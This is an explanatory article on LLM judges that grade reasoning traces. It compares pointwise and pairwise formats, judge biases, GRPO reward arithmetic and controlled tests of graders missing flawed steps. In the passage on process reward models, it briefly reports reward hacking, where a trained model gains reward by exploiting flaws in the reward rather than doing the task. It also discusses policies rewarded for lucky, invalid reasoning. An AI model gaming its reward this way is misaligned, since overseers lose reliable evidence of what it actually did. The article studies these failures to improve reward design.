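# Pairwise and pointwise LLM judges for reasoning traces: bias, human agreement and use as a reward

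## What it means to judge a reasoning trace

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to evaluate another model's output. Developers use such judges to rank chatbots, sort training data and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. Judges often evaluate a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. A judge can grade one trace at a time (pointwise scoring) or choose the better of two traces for the same problem (pairwise judging). Researchers still disagree about which format is more trustworthy, and much of the disagreement concerns traces that reach the right conclusion through incorrect steps.

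For many problems, a program can check the answer against a key, so that step doesn't need a judge. But this check doesn't show whether the reasoning steps support the answer. That matters to a reader who wants to reuse the method on another problem, and to anyone training a model, because rewarding right answers reinforces whatever reasoning came before them.

### Four solutions to one problem

Take the problem "Write 16/64 in lowest terms." Here are four ways a model might respond.

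| Name | Steps | Final answer | Steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | 16 divides both numbers. 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4. | 1/4 | sound | right |
| Lucky solution | There is a 6 on top and a 6 below. Cancel them. That leaves 1 over 4. | 1/4 | unsound | right |
| Slip | 16 divides both numbers. 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4. | 4/1 | sound | wrong |
| Failed solution | Subtract 10 from top and bottom to get 6/54. Divide both by 6. | 1/9 | unsound | wrong |

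The example of cancelling the sixes comes from *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to illustrate numerical coincidence, one of six observed ways a model reached right answers through invalid steps. Cancelling the sixes in 16/62 gives 1/2, but the true value is 8/31. The solution with the slip repeats the sound solution word for word, then turns the fraction upside down in the last line. Someone who reads only the last line will classify the sound and failed solutions correctly but misjudge the reasoning in the other two. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) makes the general point that correct reasoning often implies a correct answer, but incorrect reasoning can still lead to one.

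*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimated that 8% of right answers on MATH, a set of competition problems, came from lucky solutions, in which the reasoning is faulty. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), annotators with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the earliest faulty step in 3,400 solutions by open models. Among solutions with right answers, they found a faulty step in 3.5% on grade-school problems, 18.8% on MATH and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level set. *ProcessBench* defined errors strictly and counted missing justifications. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave college-level science and engineering questions to a mix of open and commercial models, and human annotators classed 16.98% of the responses as lucky guesses.

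By contrast, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare on MATH-500, a subset of MATH. Wang and colleagues argue that a mathematical problem has so many possible answers that bad reasoning seldom lands on the right one. Some of the difference from ProcessBench's results may come from stronger solvers or a looser definition of error. The checker, Gemini 2.5 Pro, may also have missed errors when it compared each solution with a reference. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) showed that language models in that role often pass flawed traces with right answers.

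Even when the answer space is large, a model may remember the right answer, and it can then write almost any reasoning before giving it. Mang and colleagues had a small model answer competition problems without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark, and for 83% of the problems where the model's trace had jumped to the right result without a derivation.

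A slip in the final answer after sound reasoning is rarer, at least in the recorded data. The ProcessBench annotators passed every step of a solution with a wrong final answer in fewer than 1% of cases, and the team discarded those cases. If a solution inverts a fraction in its last line, an annotator who counts that line as a step will mark it as an error. Whether the reasoning is sound therefore depends on where it ends, and a judge's instructions need to specify that.

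### The two formats

A pointwise judge receives a problem and one trace, and returns a grade. A minimal prompt might read:

> Below are a problem and one solution. Grade the reasoning from 1 (no step is valid) to 10 (every step follows). Judge the steps, not the final answer. Reply with the grade only.

A pairwise judge receives the problem and two traces:

> Below are a problem and two solutions, X and Y. Which one reasons better? Judge the steps, not the final answers. Reply X, Y or TIE.

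Small choices in these prompts change what a verdict means. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses a single yes/no question about whether the answer and the reasoning are both correct. A "no" can mean that only the reasoning is wrong, only the answer is wrong, or both are. Wang, Guo and colleagues asked the general-purpose models they tested as judges for separate verdicts on the derivation and the answer, which distinguishes these cases.

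Pairwise prompts differ mainly in how they handle ties. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes versions with two options (a forced choice), three (with a tie) and four (with separate ties for two good responses and two bad ones). The four-option version is useful because it lets the judge distinguish a tie between two sound solutions from a tie between two lucky ones.

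Pairwise judging also takes more judgments than pointwise grading. Eight traces need eight pointwise grades but 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. To get a single number per trace from comparisons, researchers usually compute a win rate, the share of comparisons that the trace wins against a stated set of opponents. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that pointwise grades may miss subtle differences between two responses and may shift if the judge model changes.

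### What else the judge may see

The prompt can include an answer key or a rubric along with the problem and the traces. An answer key gives the correct final answer, 1/4 in this example, so it separates the sound solution from the slip but not from the lucky one. A rubric lists what a good solution must do or avoid, such as "divides numerator and denominator by a common factor". For this purpose, Mang and colleagues wrote a rubric for each problem.

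A reference trace is an additional worked solution that can serve as a guide or an opponent. A guide shows the judge what good reasoning looks like, and the judge evaluates only the other trace or traces in the prompt. An opponent is one of the two traces in a pairwise comparison, and the judge must say whether the candidate beats it. Suppose the sound solution is the reference and the lucky solution is the candidate. If the reference is a guide, the judge must turn any difference it finds into a grade. If it is an opponent, the judge must pick one of the two traces, and the answers give it no reason to prefer either because both are 1/4. People say "with a reference" for both arrangements, but evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

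Zheng, Chiang and colleagues ran a small early test of giving the judge a reference solution. They had GPT-4 compare answers to ten mathematics questions, each in both orders, and counted how often it called a wrong answer correct. It did so in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and in 3 when the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had written beforehand. When the question was the total price of some books, GPT-4 got $280 working alone, but as a judge it endorsed an answer of $295 and changed its own addition to match. The model is long out of date and the test concerned answers, not steps, but it shows why people supply references. The text being judged can lead a judge away from the answer it would have reached alone.

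References can also be wrong. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) translated human-written derivations into formal logic and manually examined 39 steps that did not follow from the premises. Of these, 21 were reasoning errors by the human author, and the other 18 came from faulty translation or dataset annotation. Even a correct reference shows only one valid route. For example, a solution that simplifies 16/64 by halving the numerator and denominator four times is as good as the sound solution in the table, though it looks very different.

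### Biases

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate reasoning higher or lower because its final answer is right or wrong, regardless of the quality of its steps. A judge with this bias overrates flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck, and underrates the sound steps in a solution where a slip makes the answer wrong. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) catalogues twelve judge biases, of which the closest is "fallacy-oversight", where a judge ignores logical errors and looks only at the result. That covers the first case but not the second. A judge can reasonably use the answer as one clue among several, since right answers and sound steps usually go together, but this becomes a problem when the answer outweighs the steps.

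Three other biases recur in the literature. Position bias is a preference for a response because of its place in the prompt. The usual precaution is to run each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and count a win only if the judge picks the same response both times. Length bias (also "verbosity bias") is a preference for longer responses even when they are no clearer or more accurate. Self-preference bias (also "self-enhancement bias") is a judge's preference for text it generated itself.

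### How a verdict becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model, called the policy, to make high-reward responses more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a simple version in which a response gets a set reward if it passes a fixed check for correctness and nothing otherwise. The check might compare a number with an answer key, run unit tests on code or, as in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), extract the chosen letter from the response to a multiple-choice question. These rewards take little compute and are hard to game when the check is reliable, but they don't show which step helped.

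GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, is a common way to train on them. An older method, PPO, needs a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, and takes its baseline from a group of responses to the same question. Response $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon},$$

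where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Now suppose the four solutions form one group. The answer check gives 1 to the sound and lucky solutions and 0 to the other two. A perfect judge that scores only the steps would give 1 to the sound solution and the slip and 0 to the other two. The advantages (ignoring $\varepsilon$) depend on how a developer combines the two scores.

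| Reward | Sound | Lucky | Slip | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check alone | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Average of answer check and perfect judge | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 1 if both approve, otherwise 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Average of answer check and a judge that looks only at the answer | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

If the reward checks only the answer, training reinforces cancelling digits exactly as strongly as dividing by 16. Wang, Guo and colleagues propose the rule in the third row. Outcome bias matters so much in training because, as the last row shows, a judge with enough of it costs money to run without changing what the policy learns.

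A judge can also provide a training signal when the answer check provides none. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that if the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns essentially nothing from that question. Judge scores can still differ among such responses. But GRPO divides by the spread within the group, so it also magnifies trivial differences in scores, including pure noise. GRPO can use a pointwise grade directly, but a pairwise verdict must first be converted to a number, such as 1 for beating a reference trace and 0 for losing to it, or a win rate against the rest of the group.

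Process reward models, another source of reward for reasoning, are trained to score each step of a trace, whereas an LLM judge usually gives one verdict on the whole. In principle, their scores show where the policy went wrong. But *VeriGate* (2026) warns that these models can be biased, badly calibrated and open to reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting flaws in the reward rather than by doing the task better. Their training labels can also depend on the outcome. Math-Shepherd, for example, was trained on labels that rated each step by how often it led to a correct final answer. Such labels can give a high rating to an invalid step, like cancelling the sixes, if it leads to the right answer.

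No judge can tell from a trace's text alone whether the policy used that reasoning, because even a sound argument may have played no part in producing the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model with verifiable rewards on 40 tasks. They cut its traces short at successive points and checked whether its answer changed. On 19 tasks, the trace had less influence on the answer after training than before.

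### Kinds of evidence

The case for and against each format rests on four kinds of evidence, including formal arguments and controlled tests. A formal argument shows what a score or a comparison can convey under stated assumptions. It holds for any judge that meets those assumptions, but it can't show that a particular model does. In a controlled test, the experimenter changes one thing, for example by replacing the sound solution with the lucky one while keeping the answer at 1/4, and checks whether the verdict changes. This can isolate a cause, but it gives a poor idea of error rates in ordinary use because planted flaws may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

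Studies of agreement with human raters can use traces as models write them, and they test whether a judge could replace those raters. But if the raters are lenient toward right answers, a judge with the same bias will agree with them closely. Training experiments compare the policies that result from different rewards, which is what developers ultimately care about. They are weaker at explaining why a policy improved. The judge may have caught lucky solutions, or its scores may only have separated responses that the answer check scored equally, and final accuracy doesn't distinguish between these causes.

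## Formal arguments: what a score and a comparison can carry

A toy model of a judge is enough to show what each format can convey. It is an illustration, and no real judge need work this way. Suppose the judge's impression of trace $i$ is a sum of four parts:

$$s_i = q_i + b\,c_i + \ell + e_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of the steps, and $c_i$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The bonus $b$ is added for a right answer regardless of the steps, so it represents outcome bias. The term $\ell$ is the judge's leniency on this problem, which is the same for every trace, and $e_i$ is noise.

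Suppose that, of the four solutions for 16/64, the sound solution and the slip each get 4 points for their steps, and the lucky and failed solutions each get 1. Suppose also that the bonus is 4, the leniency is 1 and the noise is zero.

| Solution | Steps | Bonus | Leniency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Lucky | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Slip | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Failed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

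The lucky solution outscores the slip because the bonus is larger than the gap in quality. Leniency instead distorts comparisons between problems. On another problem, where the judge's leniency is 0, the same four kinds of solution would score 8, 5, 4 and 1. A developer who keeps every trace that scores at least 6 would keep the lucky solution on the first problem and discard an equally bad one on the second.

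Now put two traces in one prompt, and suppose the judge prefers the one with the higher score. Its verdict depends on the margin:

$$s_i - s_j = (q_i - q_j) + b\,(c_i - c_j) + (e_i - e_j)$$

Leniency always cancels, but the bonus cancels only if both answers are right or both are wrong. The lucky solution loses to the sound one by 3, entirely because of quality. The slip loses to the sound one by 4, entirely because of the bonus, since its steps are just as good. The slip beats the failed solution by 3, on quality alone.

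So a pairwise comparison between a candidate trace and a reference trace should remove outcome bias when both answers are right or both are wrong. A developer needs an answer key to match traces this way. The bias should remain when only one answer is right. It should also remain when the judge grades a single trace and uses the reference only as a guide, because the grade still includes the bonus for a correct answer.

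In this model, comparing every candidate with the same opponent subtracts the same number from each score, so it changes the pass mark but not the order of the candidates. Against the sound solution, for example, scores of 9, 6, 5 and 2 become margins of 0, −3, −4 and −7. If pairwise judging ranks traces better in practice, the reason must be something the model leaves out.

One possibility is a ceiling on the grades. If grades stop at 10 and the leniency is 5, the sound solution's 13 and the lucky solution's 10 both become 10, while a direct comparison could still detect the gap of 3. Another is shared noise. If each impression has noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the two noises have correlation $\rho$, the margin has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. The margin is less noisy than a single impression only if $\rho$ is above one half, and if the noises are uncorrelated, its variance is twice as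 large.

The model also makes comparison look better than it is in one respect. A judge may stop reading carefully once it has seen a right answer, rather than simply add points for it. Quality then counts for only a fraction $k$ of its usual weight whenever the answer is right. The margin between the sound and lucky solutions shrinks from 3 to $3k$, which leaves only noise if $k$ is zero, and matching the answers can't restore it.

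### From margins to win rates

Real judges don't pick the same winner every time. The usual way to turn a margin into a probability is the Bradley–Terry model, which Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\gamma_A - \gamma_B)}}$$

where $\gamma_A$ and $\gamma_B$ are the latent qualities of the two responses. If the scores in the table stand in for these, the sound solution beats the lucky one 95% of the time, and the lucky one beats the slip 73% of the time. The formula also works backward, so that an observed preference $p$ implies a gap of $\ln(p/(1-p))$. But the gap carries no label. Nothing in the number indicates whether it came from the steps or from the bonus.

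Position bias adds one more term to the margin, in favor of, say, whichever trace comes first. Instead of counting only the wins that survive a swap of order, a developer can average the two verdicts. Let $J(a,b)$ be the judge's preference for $a$, between 0 and 1, when $a$ comes first. Both Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *Gained In Translation*, and Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, use

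$$\tilde J(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(a,b) + 1 - J(b,a)\big]$$

which guarantees that $\tilde J(a,b) + \tilde J(b,a) = 1$. If first place is worth 1 point, a trace gets 0.73 against an equal when it comes first and 0.27 when it comes second, and the average is exactly 0.5. The sound solution gets 0.98 and 0.88 against the lucky one, for an average of 0.93, close to the unbiased 0.95. If first place is worth 10 points, however, the same pair gives roughly 1 and 0, which again averages to 0.5. Averaging turns a judge that ignores content into one that reports ties. It can't recover a verdict that the judge never reached.

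A trace's win rate within a group of $G$ is its average preference over the others:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \tilde J(i,j)$$

If the judge always picks the higher score, the win rates are 1 for the sound solution, 2/3 for the lucky one, 1/3 for the slip and 0 for the failed one. A judge with no bonus would tie the sound solution with the slip, giving each a win rate of 5/6, and tie the lucky solution with the failed one, giving each 1/6. A win rate over a mixed group therefore keeps the outcome bias, because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer includes the whole bonus.

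### When preferences go in circles

So far we have assumed that each trace has a single score, but a pairwise judge's preferences may not fit one. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its preferences are intransitive and no score can reproduce them, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. Sensible criteria can produce such a cycle. Suppose a judge ranks three traces on rigor, completeness and clarity (3 is best) and prefers whichever of two traces ranks higher on at least two criteria.

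| Trace | Rigor | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If A beats B on rigor and clarity, B beats C on rigor and completeness, and C beats A on completeness and clarity, then picking the winner on most of these three criteria produces a cycle. Xu and colleagues suspect that unstated criteria have a similar effect when a judge compares responses of similar quality, and that position bias makes the effect worse.

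Their measure is the percentage of non-transitive cases, or PNT. The judge compares three models' responses to the same instruction, pair by pair, and PNT is the share of instructions for which the three verdicts don't fit any ranking. An average preference between 0.475 and 0.525 counts as a tie. Three verdicts with three possible outcomes each make 27 patterns, and 13 of them fit a ranking if ties are allowed. Of the other 14, only two are cycles. The remaining 12 all involve a tie, as when A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. (The published list also has 14 entries, but in two of them B beats both A and C, which fits a ranking perfectly well. They look like misprints for patterns in which B ties with C.)

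A high PNT can therefore reflect indecision more than circular preferences. With GPT-3.5-Turbo judging three closely matched models, PNT fell from 20.87% to 1.99% when Xu and colleagues removed the tie band. PNT also ignores how strong each preference is. If the judge prefers A to B and B to C, each with probability 0.8, the Bradley–Terry model implies a probability of 0.94 for A over C. An observed 0.6 would be far from that, but PNT would still count the three preferences as transitive. Xu and colleagues therefore add a softer measure, which predicts each preference from the other two and averages the distance between prediction and observation.

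Win rates remain usable when a judge's preferences cycle. In a cycle of three traces, each wins one of its two comparisons, so all have a win rate of 0.5 and training favors none of them. If a fourth trace, D, loses to all three, the win rates become 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 0. Training then favors the first three equally over D, which is reasonable given the judge's preferences.

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result by treating training as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the response the judge prefers. The solution, called the Minimax Winner, is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, it picks A, B and C with probability 1/3 each. Because the game is symmetric, one policy can play against itself, and the reward for a response is how often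 the judge prefers it to other responses from the current policy. The average of the policies over training provably approaches a Minimax Winner if the learning rule is "no-regret", meaning that its average shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight shrinks to zero.

The result applies to the average policy, not necessarily the last one. The experiments used simulated control tasks and small choice problems, not language models. The result also treats the judge's preferences as the goal, so if the judge prefers lucky solutions to slips, the Minimax Winner does too. When a single score explains all the preferences, the Minimax Winner is the policy that maximizes that score, so robustness to cycles brings no benefit.

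The theorem also requires opponents to be drawn from the current policy. With a single fixed opponent, the verdict depends on which one is chosen. In the cycle above, A beats B but loses to C. Xu and colleagues saw model rankings shift when they changed the baseline model, and using a single reference trace has the same weakness.

### Four traces in one GRPO group

GRPO already makes a comparison of sorts, because it measures each reward against the group's average. Take the pointwise scores 9, 6, 5 and 2. Their mean is 5.5, so the deviations are 3.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −3.5. The squared deviations average 6.25, which makes the standard deviation 2.5, and dividing by it gives these advantages:

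| Reward | Sound | Lucky | Slip | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise score | +1.40 | +0.20 | −0.20 | −1.40 |
| Win rate in the group | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

On the stricter problem the scores are 8, 5, 4 and 1, but the advantages are unchanged. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves the general rule that adding a constant to every reward in a group has no effect on the advantages. GRPO therefore removes leniency without any pairwise judging, and it also removes the bonus if all the answers in the group have the same status. Comparison removes the same two things in the additive model. On the mixed group here, the win rate does more harm than the score. It depends only on the order of the answers, not on the margins between them, so the lucky solution's narrow lead over the slip grows from 0.40 to 0.89.

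The cancellation depends on the developer adding the judge's score to the reward. Han and colleagues multiply instead. In their system, TraceLift, one model (the planner) writes the reasoning and a second, frozen model (the executor) uses it to produce the answer. The reward is

$$R_i = \tfrac{1}{2}X_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,m_i u_i$$

where $X_i$ is 1 if the executor's answer passes the check, $m_i$ is a quality score for the reasoning, and $u_i$ is the uplift, meaning the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it. Leniency inside $m_i$ gets multiplied by an uplift that differs from trace to trace, so it survives normalization.

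Their lemma concerns a judge that gives every trace in the group the same score $c$. Let $p_i$ be the executor's chance of success with trace $i$, and $p_0$ its chance with no reasoning. The expected reward is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}p_i + \tfrac{1}{2}c\,(p_i - p_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+c)\,p_i - \tfrac{1}{2}c\,p_0$$

Because the last term is the same for every trace and the factor in front of $p_i$ is positive, the reward ranks the traces by the executor's success rate, and the judge does not affect the order. Real judges can come close to this condition. When Han and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, grade the reasoning against a rubric, 573 of 600 logged scores were at the maximum.

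Han and colleagues extend the conclusion to scores that are almost constant, but that step needs care because the effect of a small score difference depends on the other rewards in the group. Suppose a developer adds the judge's score to a 0-or-1 answer check, and the judge gives 1.0 to three traces and 0.9 to the fourth. If the marked-down trace is one of two with right answers, the rewards are 2.0, 1.9, 1.0 and 1.0. The deduction has little effect, and the trace's advantage is still +0.89. If all four answers are right, the rewards are 2.0, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0. The deduction is then the only difference between the rewards, and the trace's advantage is −1.73. TraceLift's formula behaves the same way when all the traces help the executor equally.

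*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "illusory advantage" for the danger that normalization exaggerates small score gaps. The paper is about training image generators, but the same algebra applies to reasoning traces. It points to a factor of $1/\sigma$ in the size of the training update, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Taken alone, that factor overstates the problem, because the gaps shrink along with $\sigma$. Scores of 0.81, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.80 give the same advantages as 1, 1, 0 and 0 (ignoring $\varepsilon$), so normalization gives a trivial gap as much weight as a serious one, but not more.

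Their remedy is to use win rates as the reward, partly because these spread out between 0 and 1. The spread doesn't help by itself, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Four traces in strict order always get the advantages in the second row of the table, however much they differ. Win rates do change which errors matter, because a small bias in the judge's impression does no harm unless it reverses the order of two traces. The case for win rates therefore depends on whether judges can order similar traces more reliably than they can score them, which is an empirical question. Another option is to change the normalization. Sutawika and colleagues train with Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation.

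### HIPPO's route from divergence to win rate

Lin and colleagues give a more ambitious argument for win rates, as the basis for a training method called HIPPO. They worry that a model has often been trained on its reinforcement learning problems before, during pretraining or fine-tuning, and can recall the answers. They imagine a contaminated policy, $\pi_C$, that relies on such recall, and they want to train the real policy, $\pi_\theta$, to stay distinguishable from it.

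The natural target is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_C)$, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. But it has no upper limit, and estimates of it get noisier as traces get longer. Lin and colleagues therefore look for something bounded that lies below it. Pinsker's inequality supplies the first link:

$$D_{KL} \ge 2\,D_{TV}^2$$

Here $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same set of traces. It never exceeds 1. If a function $T$ grades traces from 0 to 1, its average grades for the two policies differ by at most $D_{TV}$, and by exactly $D_{TV}$ if $T$ separates the policies as well as possible.

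The final move is to let $T$ be a trace's win rate against traces from the contaminated policy. With a symmetric judge, contaminated traces win half their comparisons with one another on average, so the contaminated policy's average grade is exactly 1/2. If $W$ is the real policy's win rate against contaminated traces, the gap is $W - \tfrac12$, and the whole chain reads

$$D_{KL} \ge 2\,D_{TV}^2 \ge 2\left(W - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

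This chain is valid, but Lin and colleagues make a stronger claim in their equation 4, which puts an approximation sign between the squared gap and $D_{TV}^2$. Only "less than or equal to" holds for an arbitrary judge. A judge that flips a coin, for example, has a gap of zero even if the two policies never produce the same trace and $D_{TV}$ is 1. The approximation therefore assumes that the judge is almost perfect at telling the policies apart. A pairwise judge can't meet that standard when the policies are far apart, because $W$ is at most 1 and the gap is therefore at most 1/2. The chain can never give a lower bound on $D_{TV}$ above 1/2.

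They then wrongly describe $|W - \tfrac12|$, without the square or the factor of 2, as a lower bound on the divergence. Suppose traces are either good or bad, the real policy writes good ones 60% of the time and the contaminated policy 40% of the time, and the judge always prefers good to bad and declares a tie otherwise. Then $W$ is 0.6 and the claimed bound is 0.1, but the divergence is only 0.081. The valid chain gives a lower bound of 0.02. The error does little harm in training, because a higher $W$ raises both expressions once $W$ is above one half.

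A bigger gap in the argument is that divergence has no direction, so a policy can differ from the contaminated one by reasoning worse or by writing in a different style. Lin and colleagues drop the absolute value because their policy's traces usually win, and from then on the judge's preference for better reasoning steers training. The mathematics supports telling the two policies apart, but rewarding better reasoning requires a further assumption about what the judge responds to.

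HIPPO's practical version moves further from the derivation. Nobody can sample from the contaminated policy directly, so HIPPO puts the correct answer in the model's prompt and uses the resulting "hinted" traces as opponents. These traces come from the same model, so they change as it trains, and a steady win rate could mean that both sides are improving. HIPPO also replaces the win rate with 1 if it is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, on the grounds that the best possible $T$ takes only those two values. But the contaminated policy's average grade then need not be 1/2, so the step that relied on that average no longer applies. Swamy and colleagues' theorem can't replace that step, because the opponents aren't ordinary samples from the current policy.

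The additive model offers a simpler defense. HIPPO compares only traces with right answers, and their opponents are given the right answer in the prompt. If the opponents repeat it, the bonus cancels in the comparison. The comparison then adds to the reward with a weight of 0.25, against 1 for a right answer. Suppose the sound solution beats most of its hinted opponents and the lucky one doesn't. Leaving out a format reward that is the same for all, the four rewards are 1.25, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.21, +0.77, −0.99 and −0.99. Training still reinforces cancelling the sixes, but less than dividing by 16. In this group, the lucky solution's advantage is negative only if the weight exceeds 2. If instead all four answers are right and two of the traces are lucky, the lucky ones get an advantage of −1 at any positive weight.

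Lin and colleagues also report a lower PNT for comparisons with hinted traces than for direct ones. Their definition partly explains the difference. In a triplet of two ordinary traces and one hinted trace, the judge compares each ordinary trace with the hinted one. The verdict between the ordinary traces comes from their scores against the hinted set, not from a third comparison. It is therefore more likely to be consistent with the other two verdicts, because it rests on the same kind of evidence.

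### Counting judge calls

The table extends the earlier count for eight traces to fixed opponents and a tournament, with every comparison run in both orders. The judge reads two traces in each pairwise call, so the last column gives the number of traces read.

| Method | Grades or comparisons | Judge calls | Traces read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One fixed opponent | 8 | 16 | 32 |
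| Swiss-style tournament | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| All pairs | 28 | 56 | 112 |
| Eight fixed opponents | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| $K$ fixed opponents | $8K$ | $16K$ | $32K$ |

Comparing all pairs of $n$ traces takes $n(n-1)$ calls, and comparing each trace with $K$ fixed opponents takes $2nK$. Fixed opponents therefore take fewer calls only when $K$ is less than $(n-1)/2$, which for eight traces means three or fewer. HIPPO samples eight ordinary traces per problem and uses eight hinted opponents, so it needs up to 128 calls per problem, or 16 for each trace with a right answer. It also has to generate the hinted traces. Sutawika and colleagues compare all pairs among eight responses for 32 problems at each of 500 training steps, which takes nearly 900,000 calls.

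The tournament in the table uses a schedule that Xu and colleagues designed for ranking models. It ranks each new entry by matching it with opponents of similar estimated strength, so the number of comparisons grows roughly as $n \log n$. The drawback for training is that the calls are hard to run in parallel, because each match depends on earlier results.

Using fewer opponents also makes the reward coarser. If every comparison ends in a win or a loss, one fixed opponent can only sort the traces into two classes, whereas a win rate against seven others can take eight values. Pointwise grading could use the 56 calls needed for all pairs to grade each of the eight traces seven times, and averaging seven grades with independent errors cuts the noise by a factor of about 2.6. An experiment that compares one grade per trace with a full round of comparisons is therefore also testing a difference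 in the number of judge calls. Repeated grading doesn't reduce the bonus, though, and if every grade is already at the ceiling, the average will be too.

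## Controlled tests of pointwise grading: right answers with flawed reasoning

A judge that favors right answers may only add a bonus for them, as in the additive model, or it may stop reading the steps carefully. To find out which real models do, researchers take solutions with right answers, break the reasoning on purpose and check whether the grade falls. Sun and colleagues did this with a set of 1,001 solutions called VAIR (Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning). They gave it to nine models, and a smaller set of the same kind to 195 people.

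### Four ways to break a solution

The tests started from problems with sound worked solutions, mainly from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In one problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The task is to find how far he rode between the stops. A sound solution is 60 − 20 = 40, then 40 − 15 = 25.

| Flaw | What changes | Result for Henry's trip |
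|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | The question loses a fact that the solution needs | The question no longer gives the second stop, but the solution still subtracts 15 |
| Shuffled reasoning | The steps appear in random order | 40 − 15 = 25. 60 − 20 = 40. |
| Missing reasoning | An essential step disappears | 60 − 20 = 40 miles left, so he rode 25 miles between stops |
| Circular reasoning | Confident assertion replaces the derivation | The distance must be 25, the only value in harmony with the trip |

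The version with the missing step is a real VAIR item, and the other three apply VAIR's recipes to the same problem. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the circular solutions and was told to sound authoritative and avoid arithmetic. The team checked every item by hand.

The grader reads a problem and a solution and grades the solution from 0 (nothing correct) to 3 (entirely correct). The prompt contains a rubric, six graded examples and an instruction to grade strictly on the validity of the reasoning. Any grade below 3 counts as detecting the flaw.

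Two control sets, each with 861 solutions, test whether a model can grade at all. One contains sound solutions with right answers, and the other contains flawed solutions with wrong answers. A grader that looked only at the answer would grade both control sets perfectly but detect none of the flaws in VAIR.

### What the models and the people did

Four of the nine models came from OpenAI (GPT o1, GPT 5, GPT 5.4 and GPT 6 Astra) and three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5). The other two were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek R1. All ran at high reasoning effort.

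| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | at least 94.7% | 80.8% |
| Give a sound solution full marks | 90.5–96.6% | 83.1% |
| Mark down a flawed solution with a wrong answer | at least 97.4% | 80.3% |
| Mark down a flawed solution with a right answer | 25.2–83.4% | 74.5% |

GPT o1 scored lowest on VAIR, at 25.2%. GPT 5 scored 51.6%, DeepSeek R1 53.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 83.4%, but still gave full marks to about one flawed solution in six. Most models caught circular reasoning, but many failed to notice shuffled steps, and all did poorly at detecting missing steps.

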